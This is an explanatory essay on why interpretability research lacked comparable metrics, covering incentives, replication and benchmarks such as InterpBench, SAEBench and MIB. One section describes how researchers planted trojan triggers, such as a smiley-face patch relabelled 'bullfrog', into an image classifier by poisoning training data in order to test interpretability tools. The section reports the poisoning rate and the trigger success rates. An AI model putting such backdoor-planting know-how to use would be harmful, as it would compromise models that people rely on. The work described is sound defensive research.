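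These experiments show that authors could have chosen a flattering metric, but not that they did. The evidence from individual papers is mixed. When Samek and colleagues introduced their deletion score, a method they had helped to invent did best. But the team that found the indirect object circuit also wrote its own criteria, and it reported that the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. Someone could settle the matter by comparing how often new methods win on metrics from the same paper with how often they win on other people's metrics, but Wang and Wang did not do this.

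A small sample from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gives some idea of the practice. In 2021 the conference accepted four papers with "interpretability" in the title. The survey author who had compared the neuron images went through all four in 2023:

| Subject | How the authors tested their work |
|---|---|
| Which training images influence a generative model | They checked that images influence themselves, showed examples of similar-looking influential images, and detected anomalies slightly better than chance. They used no baselines. |
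| A logical language for describing models | They timed how long a program took to check statements about decision trees. |
| Removing redundant patches in image transformers | They showed example maps and called them obviously better than those of other methods. |
| Training networks to have cleaner saliency maps | They reported several scores and compared them with a random baseline, but not with earlier methods of the same kind. |

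The reviewer concluded that none of the four evaluations would convince an engineer, and that researchers usually chose their own evaluations, which let them pick measures that made their technique look good. The reviewer included every paper that matched the search, which ruled out choosing bad examples, but four is a small sample. Even if only half of all interpretability papers had weak evaluations, all four papers in a random sample would have them about 6% of the time. One person judged the papers by their usefulness to engineers, which was not the aim of the paper on logic. The four papers also covered such different subjects that they would have needed different tests even if no author had wanted to look good.

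### Little credit for checking

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) says that researchers get little reward for checking other people's results. Checking takes time and money, and authors with deadlines gain more from writing a new paper than from what the paper calls "cleaning work". Such work brings little prestige and does little for a career, especially if it concerns a small part of somebody else's paper.

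Lipton and Steinhardt likewise say that reviewers in machine learning highly value technical novelty. A new metric offers that novelty, unlike an existing one. Early in Lipton's doctoral studies, an experienced colleague said that a paper needed more equations because reviewers find them convincing, not because the argument required them. If this is typical, authors have a reason to present a new formula even where an existing one would do. Both papers rely on their authors' experience rather than on surveys of researchers about what had helped or harmed their careers.

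Authors seem to have even less to gain from running a rival's test. The rival may have built the test around a property of their own method, and a poor score gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. This account of how authors reason is plausible, but it is a guess. It would fit the fact that the human test by Zimmermann and colleagues was affordable but never became standard, though some researchers also had scientific reasons to avoid it.

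There is better evidence that checking was rare and that it finds faults. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that reviewers mostly judge the written account because they often lack the time or resources to run the code. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Bai and colleagues built a program that reruns experiments and tried it on 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research, which three of the researchers also checked by hand. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. The program found 67 of the 87 problems the human checkers found, and 51 they missed.

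One of the 30 concerned a circuit for predicting acronyms. The correlation between the circuit's outputs and the model's was 0.66 in the report but 0.72 in the replication, because the original code had computed it on only some of the examples. The omission made the circuit look worse, but a reader could not have noticed it from the report.

The 90% figure overstates how unreliable published research is. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 pieces, and people produced the other 10. A single failure on the checklist was enough for a piece to count toward the 90%, and some failures were as minor as a missing software package. Still, checking each piece in the study took a person about 2.2 hours, even with the code and data at hand.

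Critical work could also bring recognition. The randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues became a standard reference for saliency maps, although they only identified faults in existing methods. Lan and colleagues describe another case, in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of network performs a task. A third paper showed that both were partly right, but that their results were not comparable because they used different experimental methods. These critical papers were also novel, because they tested whole families of methods or offered a new framework. It is harder to find researchers who gained recognition for rerunning one experiment and reporting that it worked.

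### What each venue asked for

Some research on neurons and circuits appeared outside the conferences. *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* came out in Distill, an online journal that operated from 2016 to 2021 and whose slogan was that machine learning research should be "Clear, Dynamic and Vivid". Its figures were often interactive, including one that let readers move a pointer over a diagram to see how a network shifts its attention among values stored in its memory. The journal also offered $10,000 prizes for communicating and refining ideas.

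To meet the review criteria in the Distill guidelines, an article had to advance the research community's discussion, communicate outstandingly well, and report its results accurately and its weaknesses openly. The criteria did not include a quantitative test or a comparison with earlier methods. Authors often needed more than 100 hours to write and illustrate an article.

Distill reviewed its articles, although the earliest went through only an informal process. Under the later rules, an editor made a first assessment, outside reviewers spent about one to three months on the article, and readers could raise objections after publication. The reviews took place on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone could read them once the article was published. Distill (2018) reported that readers had sent corrections and started discussions with authors.

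The editors of Distill founded the journal so that explanations and visualisations would earn academic credit, but in their closing statement (2021) they wrote that they no longer believed this had worked. They thought open-minded institutions would have taken good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded. In their view, the main obstacle to more such articles was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills required, rather than the lack of a venue.

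The statement is evidence against the idea that researchers made vivid figures mainly to advance their academic careers. Attention could still have been a reward, since the journal's articles had tens of thousands of readers. Editors also wrote a considerable share of the articles, among them Olah and Nick Cammarata, who led *Zoom In*. Editors could not handle the review of their own articles, but some critics still saw the journal as a way for editors to promote their work, so Distill declined to publish several editors' articles.

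The editors expected most research to move to self-publication, and much of the circuits research did. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long articles and short monthly notes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, not a mature paper. Other groups posted on forums, where anyone could comment but no editor could require another experiment before publication.

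Authors who publish this way often ask colleagues for comments first. Distill's editors considered this informal review faster and more constructive than ordinary peer review, because the reviewers want to help someone they know. For the same reason, the reviewers may be less likely to insist that the author run a rival's test. But ordinary peer review did not produce common measures either, as the saliency-map papers show.

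### Pictures, numbers and favourable results

Olah and Jermyn make almost the opposite claim about what scientific culture rewards. They think summary statistics are popular partly because they are "defensible", meaning that a researcher who presents data in a common format can always say the work is at least science. They also cite convenience, since a line plot needs only one number per point and works in any field, whereas richer data often require researchers to build a special display.

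Lipton and Steinhardt offer some support for this view. They describe an attitude that strong results excuse weak arguments, and suggest that reviewers may feel they have to accept a paper with strong quantitative findings even when they see its flaws. Rejecting it might achieve little, because the authors may submit it unchanged to the next conference.

The two accounts are compatible if authors were rewarded for any favourable result. A Distill author could present a beautiful picture of a neuron and a conference author a high score, and neither would have gained much from showing a typical neuron or a comparison that a rival's method won. This also explains why adding numbers did not make results comparable, because an author who needs a favourable number has no reason to prefer a shared metric. An explanation that covers both pictures and numbers is broad enough to fit much of the evidence,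 but it would be wrong if papers reported failures as readily as successes, or if methods did as well on other people's metrics as on those chosen by their own authors.

The trend away from purely anecdotal evaluation in Nauta and colleagues' review is evidence against the simplest incentive explanation, that vivid examples were enough. If pictures alone had brought the greatest rewards, authors would have had no reason to add measurements. They may still have chosen flattering pictures, because a paper with one score and a page of selected heat maps counts as quantitative. The trend also doesn't show how often authors chose their own metrics, which may have become more common as reviewers asked for numbers. The review covers conference papers, not Distill or the laboratory websites.

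Incentives alone can't explain why interpretability lacked comparable measures, because the same incentives existed throughout machine learning. Researchers in image classification faced the same conferences, journalists and pressure for novelty, yet they had ImageNet. Incentives probably do the most damage where no accepted test limits an author's choices.

An accepted test does not remove the temptation to overstate progress. Lipton and Steinhardt describe how researchers credited a series of improvements in language modelling to new network designs. When another group carefully tuned the settings of all the models, a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best. In research on search engines, papers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines, and a long series of reported improvements added up to little real progress. But because these fields had common tests, researchers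 could later discover the problem.

### A proposal to reward checking

Lan and colleagues want researchers to be rewarded for checking claims. They propose a website where people can post replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and criticisms of mechanistic claims, and where others can comment or continue the work at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where it is hard for newcomers to find and may be deleted. Researchers would use the website to write guidelines, such as testing methods on random examples and reporting the failures. Software would also record which evidence each claim depends on and warn people who follow a claim if one of its assumptions turns out to be false.

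The site would give credit in three ways. Reviewers could build a public portfolio and show it to employers, much as programmers show their code. Researchers could list negative results that never became papers. Anyone who corrected or replicated part of a study would be listed as a partial contributor.

One objection to formal standards is that they could discourage original research. Lan and colleagues reply that their guidelines would be minimal and open to revision. Lipton and Steinhardt, who want stricter standards across machine learning, concede that strictness has drawbacks. The AlexNet paper introduced several techniques at once without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary, but waiting for those tests might not have been worth the delay.

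The proposal addresses the lack of replication more than authors' freedom to choose their own metrics. People could use the site to show that a metric is misleading, but authors could still use it. The site also had no users as of 2026, and a reviewing portfolio helps a researcher only if employers value it. Distill's editors had similarly hoped that a new venue could win academic credit for work that institutions overlooked, but after four years they concluded that it had not.

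## Known-answer models and shared benchmarks: whether the obstacles could be removed

Attempts to fix the lack of comparable measures also test the explanations for it. If the obstacle was missing ground truth, researchers should be able to produce meaningful scores by building networks whose workings are known. If the obstacle was that every paper chose its own metric, a shared set of tasks should be enough. Researchers have tried both, and each has solved part of the problem.

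### Planted triggers

The simplest way to get a known answer is to generate artificial data. Hooker and colleagues did this in 2018 with 16 features, only four of which carried information. But such data only shows which features would help a network, not which ones a given network uses, because a network can ignore a feature that carries the same information as another. Later researchers therefore tried to control the network itself.

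In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to make particular mistakes and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find them. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, pasted a small smiley face into about one of every 3,000 training images, and changed those images' labels to "bullfrog". After two more passes through the training data, the network classified 95.8% of new photographs with the smiley face as bullfrogs, whatever else the photographs showed. Security researchers call such a planted rule a trojan, and the smiley face is its trigger.

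The network received twelve triggers. Four were patches like the smiley face, and four were styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole picture. The other four were everyday objects that some photographs already contained. A fork, for example, made the network label a photograph "cicada". The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

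Casper and colleagues gave 16 saliency methods pictures that contained a patch and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Most struggled to beat an edge detector. Earlier tests were flawed because researchers pasted an object into a picture and assumed that the network ignored it. Casper and colleagues had instead made the network use the patch and measured how often it did. The patch's location is still an imperfect standard, because the network may need only part of the patch, such as one colour.

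They then tested nine methods that create pictures meant to reveal what leads a network to a given answer, without giving the methods access to the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people were right less than half the time on average, and no method worked in general for the styles. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods at once did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

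This benchmark comes close to a comparable measure. The network, the triggers and the calculation are fixed, the score expected from guessing is known, and a person who picks the right trigger has learned something true about the network. But Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. The results may also depend on details of the survey, because it used only twelve triggers and one kind of multiple-choice question.

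The benchmark also had the problem of researchers choosing the metric for their own methods. Two of the nine methods were new, and the best of the seven older ones came from an earlier paper by Casper. These three were among the four best performers. The participants had no reason to favour them, but the result would be more convincing if a group with no method in the comparison had designed the test.

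### Transformers with known programs

Planting a trigger gives researchers only one known fact about a network. To know everything about a network, they can write it themselves. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and neuron layers can do, and Tracr builds the parts that carry them out. One such program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The paper proposes using compiled transformers as test cases for interpretability tools, but says researchers will probably never compile a full language model this way.

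Compiled transformers also look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that they never store several features in the same neurons. A search method that does well on such a network might fail on an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained transformers to follow a known program instead of compiling them. Their procedure combines four steps:

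1. They assign each step of the program to a part of the transformer, such as an attention head.
2. They run the program and the transformer on one input, but replace the value of one step, and the activation of the matching part, with those from another input. Training adjusts the weights until the two outputs agree.
3. They replace the activations of parts that have no assigned step, and training adjusts the weights until this no longer changes the answer.
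4. They also train the transformer to do the task normally, without any replacements.

The third step was a new addition to an existing technique. Without it, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 could give the right answer for every x and pass the second test even if a part with no assigned role did some of the computation.

InterpBench contains 86 of these transformers. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write 26 of the programs and took 59 from another collection. The last transformer follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit from GPT-2 small. Each transformer took about one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. Compared with compiled transformers, these have weight distributions much closer to those of ordinary trained networks, and they also respond to ablations more like ordinary networks do.

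Known answers made at least one comparison clearer. When the inventors of ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, tested it against a rival method, partly on circuits that people had found by hand, ACDC did not clearly win. On 16 known-answer models from InterpBench, it clearly beat the rival, and the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 0.0004.

Methods that succeed on these models may still fail on ordinary ones. Each InterpBench transformer does only one task, so it has few features and doesn't need to store several in the same neurons. The one with the indirect object circuit has 6 layers of 4 heads, compared with 12 layers of 12 in GPT-2 small. The training also enforces a clean division between the circuit and the rest of the model, which ordinary training does not do, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show.

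### One known program, two correct circuits

Complete knowledge of a network doesn't always settle which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with the compiled transformer that counts the letter x. It has two layers, and the attention head in the second layer has a direct connection from the input, which it uses only to get the position of each character.

Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on how researchers ablate it. If they replace its activation with one from another text, nothing changes, because the third character is in the third position in every text, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. If they replace the activation with zeros, the head loses its information about positions, so the connection does count as part of the circuit.

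ACDC's inventors had earlier tested three search methods on this transformer, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The inventors had compared the methods' results with the circuit that is correct when activations are replaced with zeros, but the methods replaced them with activations from other inputs, or approximated the effect of doing so. Miller and colleagues used the circuit that is correct for activations from other inputs, and had all three methods search for connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. The result was the same for a second program, which reverses a sequence.

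The same ambiguity affects InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the network outside the imposed circuit can still add a constant to the output. Replacing those parts' activations with ones from another input leaves the constant in place, whereas replacing them with zeros can remove it. The imposed circuits are therefore correct for one kind of ablation but not necessarily for others. Building the network gives researchers a known answer, but they still have to agree on what counts as "the circuit".

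### Early shared tests for feature attribution

Other groups tried to standardise the tests instead of the networks. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, covers seven collections of English text in which people marked the passages that justify each answer. One set of its scores measures plausibility, meaning how far a model's explanation overlaps with the marked passages. Two other scores measure how much the model's confidence falls when researchers delete the passages the explanation highlights, and when they keep only those passages. ERASER fixed the texts and the formulas, but groups could use their own models, so a better deletion score could come from a different model rather than a better explanation.

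Quantus, a software library from 2022, gathered more than two dozen metrics for evaluating feature attribution so that groups could compute each one the same way. Its users still chose which metrics to report and which networks and data to use.

OpenXAI, also from 2022, went further and combined fixed datasets, trained models, metrics and public leaderboards. It focused on data in tables, such as records of loan applicants. For some of its simplest models, it used each feature's weight as ground truth. This check is sound for a weighted sum, but it provides little evidence about whether a method works on a deep network.

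All three made it easier to compare methods but did not unite the field. They covered only explanations that score parts of an input, so they were no use to researchers who studied neurons or circuits. Each also reported several metrics, which could rank methods differently, so authors could still emphasise the one that suited them. Meanwhile, researchers kept proposing new metrics.

### RAVEL and SAEBench

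From 2024, several benchmarks tested methods for studying the internals of language models. RAVEL (2024) tests whether a method can separate one fact about an entity from other facts about it. For example, a model's activations for the word "Paris" hold information about the city's country, continent and language. To test whether a method has found the part that holds the continent, researchers replace that part with the corresponding part of the activations for Tokyo. If the method has isolated the continent, the model's output should place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there.

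*MIB*, the paper on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a version of RAVEL in which half of the questions concern the replaced attribute and half concern another one. The simplest baseline, which replaces the whole activation, scores about 45% to 53% on average because it also changes the answers that should stay the same. RAVEL thus provides a shared task, a fixed calculation and a baseline. It also rules out changing everything at once as a way of scoring well without understanding.

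*SAEBench* (2025) combines eight evaluations of sparse autoencoders, one based on RAVEL. Another measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from a few of an autoencoder's learned units. A third has language models describe units and predict their activity from the descriptions, as OpenAI's researchers did for neurons in 2023.

Two more evaluations remove units and measure the effect. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is male. They remove the units most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the units most important for recognising one profession and check whether the classifiers for other professions still work.

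By 2026 SAEBench had become the de facto standard for sparse autoencoders, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. It therefore met a condition that most earlier metrics had failed, because different groups kept using it. Chanin investigated whether its scores were good evidence of quality. Running each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, with nothing changed but the random choices, gave an estimate of how large a difference between two scores must be before it means anything:

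| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising concepts from 5 units, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Separating attributes (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Describing units with a language model | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 units | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, two autoencoders would have to differ by almost the whole average score before a single comparison could be trusted.

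Chanin also tracked the scores during autoencoder training. With 500 units removed, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both got worse as training continued, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Most of the evaluations also did not reliably distinguish the small design changes that papers usually compare. Chanin trained four similar designs from three random starting points each, and for nine of the scores, a different design scored best from each starting point. Only seven of 34 measures could separate the designs with confidence, and four of those measured only how accurately the autoencoder reproduces activations.

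Data with known answers also helped test benchmark scores. SynthSAEBench generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some of which can appear only when a broader feature is present. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, measured how well each recovered the true features, and compared the results with versions of the SAEBench scores. When many units were removed, autoencoders that recovered the features better scored worse on spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends against using either this evaluation or targeted probe perturbation.

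The artificial activations favor sparse autoencoders, however, because each is a sum of a small number of features, and sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that real activations have this form. If that assumption is wrong for language models, an autoencoder that recovers the artificial features well may still describe a real model badly. Chanin also could not check the evaluations that depend on language, because the artificial features don't correspond to words or facts.

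### The circuit track of the 2025 benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is the broadest attempt so far to give circuit research a common scale. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model stores a piece of information. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. Researchers had studied the first two extensively, so Mueller and colleagues added two less-studied tasks to prevent methods from succeeding merely by being adapted to familiar examples.

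The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the official scores come from a private test set. For the task of identifying indirect objects, the private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

For every prompt, Mueller and colleagues supply a fixed second prompt, often one with a different correct answer. When a method submits a circuit, the test replaces the activations outside it with those from the second prompt. This settles several of the choices that had made earlier circuit scores incomparable, including what to put in place of an ablated activation. The test then calculates faithfulness from logit differences, here the logit of the correct answer to the first prompt minus that of the correct answer to the second:

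faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (whole model − empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every part ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it favours the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Methods submit circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to 50%. To compare circuits made of heads with circuits made of connections, the benchmark counts a head as all of its outgoing connections. Two metrics then summarise how faithfulness changes with size:

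- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a constant faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

Neither number means much without a baseline. Suppose a method is worthless, and its circuits recover nothing even with half of the connections. Faithfulness then stays at 0 up to a size of 0.5, and the calculation draws a straight line from there to 1 for the whole model:

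CPR = ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

CMD = (0.5 × 1) + (½ × 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

A CPR of 0.25 indicates failure, though it might look like a modest success. Mueller and colleagues also tested random circuits, which had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. The areas also give little weight to small circuits, which are easier for a person to understand than large ones. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections make up only about 1% of the area.

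Mueller and colleagues use two metrics because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two purposes. Some researchers wanted to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others wanted every part that affects the result, including those that suppress the right answer. CPR suits the first purpose and CMD the second. No series of circuits can do very well on both, because circuits with a CPR far above 1 outperform the full model, and CMD penalizes any difference from the model's performance.

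In a contest that used the benchmark later that year, one entry had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). A CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43, so the method must have selected a different series of circuits for each metric. Both scores are legitimate, but the method gives two answers to the question of which circuit GPT-2 uses.

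Following the approach of InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known indirect object circuit. This let them measure how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it; guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. The method that ablates each connection in turn and measures the exact effect scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random circuits, yet it had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. These results show that a method can find circuits that closely match a real model's behaviour and still fail to find a known circuit in another model. They don't prove that CMD is misleading, because the two models differ greatly and the researchers used fewer examples for this slow method.

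### The track for stored information

In the other track, the benchmark's designers write a hypothesis about how a model does a task as a small program with named steps. In the program for addition, for example, one step records whether to carry a 1. A method has to find the part of the model's activations that holds this value.

The test uses pairs of sums, such as 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. The first sum requires carrying a 1, and the second does not. If researchers insert the carry from the second sum into the program while it computes the first, the program's answer changes from 42 to 32. If the method has found the right part of the model, making the same swap there should also produce 32. The score is the share of swaps for which the program and the model give the same answer. Replacing the whole activation again serves as a baseline. For the indirect-object task, the score is instead the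 error in predicting the model's logit difference.

No method did well at finding the carry. Average scores for the model Gemma 2 were no better than chance. For Llama 3.1, the best method scored 54%, compared with 35% for the baseline. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry a 1 at all, or that they may store the carry in a form these methods cannot detect. The first possibility is realistic, since Anthropic's researchers found that a Claude model adds two numbers in a different way. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a low score whether the method is bad or the designers' hypothesis is wrong.

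Across both tracks, methods that estimate each connection's effect and methods trained on the hypothesised variable did best, while sparse autoencoder units did no better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues regard such clear differences as evidence of "real progress" in the field. According to the conference summary of *MIB*, newer methods generally did better than older ones.

The contest produced an early example of measurable progress. On the RAVEL questions for Llama 3.1, the best published averages had been 75% for continents, 58% for countries and 63% for languages. A new method raised them to 84%, 70% and 72%. The data, model and calculation had not changed, so the increase is a real improvement on this test.

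This gain may not reflect an equal gain in understanding. The new method and a more flexible version of it use non-linear functions to look for the information. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible functions can find almost any variable, even one the model does not contain. Researchers had met the same problem years earlier with probes that learned a task themselves instead of detecting what a network had learned. The contest had no control to rule out this problem.

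Only four teams took part. They entered ten methods, and just one team entered the track for stored information. Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks, perhaps because the teams lacked computing power or time. No circuit method won overall, because the best one depended on the metric.

### Which benchmarks could have come earlier

Some of these tests depended on recent work. A benchmark for circuits in language models needs tasks that researchers know how to study, and Wang and colleagues published the indirect object circuit only in 2022. It also needs open models that can do more than one task. GPT-2 small answers 92% of the indirect object prompts correctly but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions. The three more capable models in the 2025 benchmark all came out in 2024, as did the large public collections of sparse autoencoders that it tests.

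Computation was also an obstacle, because measuring the exact effect of every connection takes a separate run of the model for each one, which is impractical for large models. In 2023 researchers began to use approximations that need only a few runs in total. Shared software reduced the work in other steps, and language models could now write test programs and describe units. For circuits, a broad benchmark therefore came only about three years after the first well-known result in a language model.

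The delay in using planted triggers is harder to explain in this way. Security researchers were planting triggers by altering training data in 2017, when ResNet-50 was available and saliency maps were four years old. Casper and colleagues did not need to run several graphics processors in parallel, and they took their saliency methods from a library released in 2019. Somebody could have run the saliency test several years before 2023, with fewer methods and less convenient software. Neither limited computing power nor missing ground truth prevented it, though the idea may seem more obvious in hindsight than it was.

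Compiled transformers fall between these cases. The transformer dates from 2017, and researchers developed RASP and the training technique behind InterpBench only in the early 2020s. Researchers studying image models could more simply set a few weights by hand. Olah and colleagues did this in 2020 to check their account of curve detectors, but not to compare methods.

### What a benchmark leaves unexplained

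A more basic objection is that a benchmark can measure whether a method finds the right parts without showing what those parts do. In the circuit track, researchers submit a list of connections or a score for each one, and don't have to describe any of the parts. The conference summary says that the track tests whether a method finds the important components "regardless of what they do". A method could therefore earn a perfect score while leaving thousands of connections unlabelled.

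The track for stored information scores methods on how well they locate concepts that the benchmark's designers have already chosen, such as a carry in arithmetic or a continent. A method would earn no points for discovering that a model uses an unexpected concept, though that is arguably the more valuable achievement.

Barez and colleagues take the objection further. Calling a unit a "borzoi detector" reflects a person's choice of words and level of detail, and several descriptions may fit the same experimental results. They ask whether researchers should expect one correct description of a mechanism or accept several. If several are acceptable, even a perfect benchmark could not single out one as correct.

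Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important, and argue that finding mechanisms and confirming them by experiment is a central goal of much of this research. They do not claim to measure understanding as a whole. Testing this one step is reasonable because nobody can explain what a part does before finding it, but a better score for finding parts doesn't show that the explanations have improved. Casper and colleagues tested something closer to understanding by asking people to identify the trigger. This was expensive, and when they tried to automate the task with a model that matches images with text, the model did worse than people.

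### The state of evaluation in November 2026

Shared benchmarks had not produced a common standard by November 2026, when Barez and colleagues still described the field's metrics as incompatible. Researchers may explain the same behaviour with attention heads, single neurons or learned units, and each kind of explanation needs different checks. Even methods with the same use can have unrelated scores. People can steer a model's output with sparse autoencoders, circuits or directions added to its activations. But they usually judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and added directions by how far they change the output.

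Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of ablation? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a noticeable effect |
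| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random start or a reworded prompt? | Similarity of the parts found in repeated runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's output |

They want researchers to report all five metrics, including unfavourable results, and to compare each method with simple alternatives such as random directions or single neurons. This would make it harder to publish only the favourable results.

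The framework does not yet fix the calculation, however. Its score for whether a circuit is sufficient divides the circuit's performance by the whole model's. The 2025 benchmark first subtracts the performance of the empty circuit from both. Suppose the whole model's logit difference is 4, the circuit's is 2, and the empty circuit's is −4, because the replaced activations favour the wrong answer:

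2026 framework: 2 / 4 = 50%

2025 benchmark: (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may suit other purposes, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that measuring all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies. They call the framework a starting point and say that turning it into shared benchmarks is still an open problem. They also leave open how to fairly compare methods with different goals, which criteria should come first, and whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.
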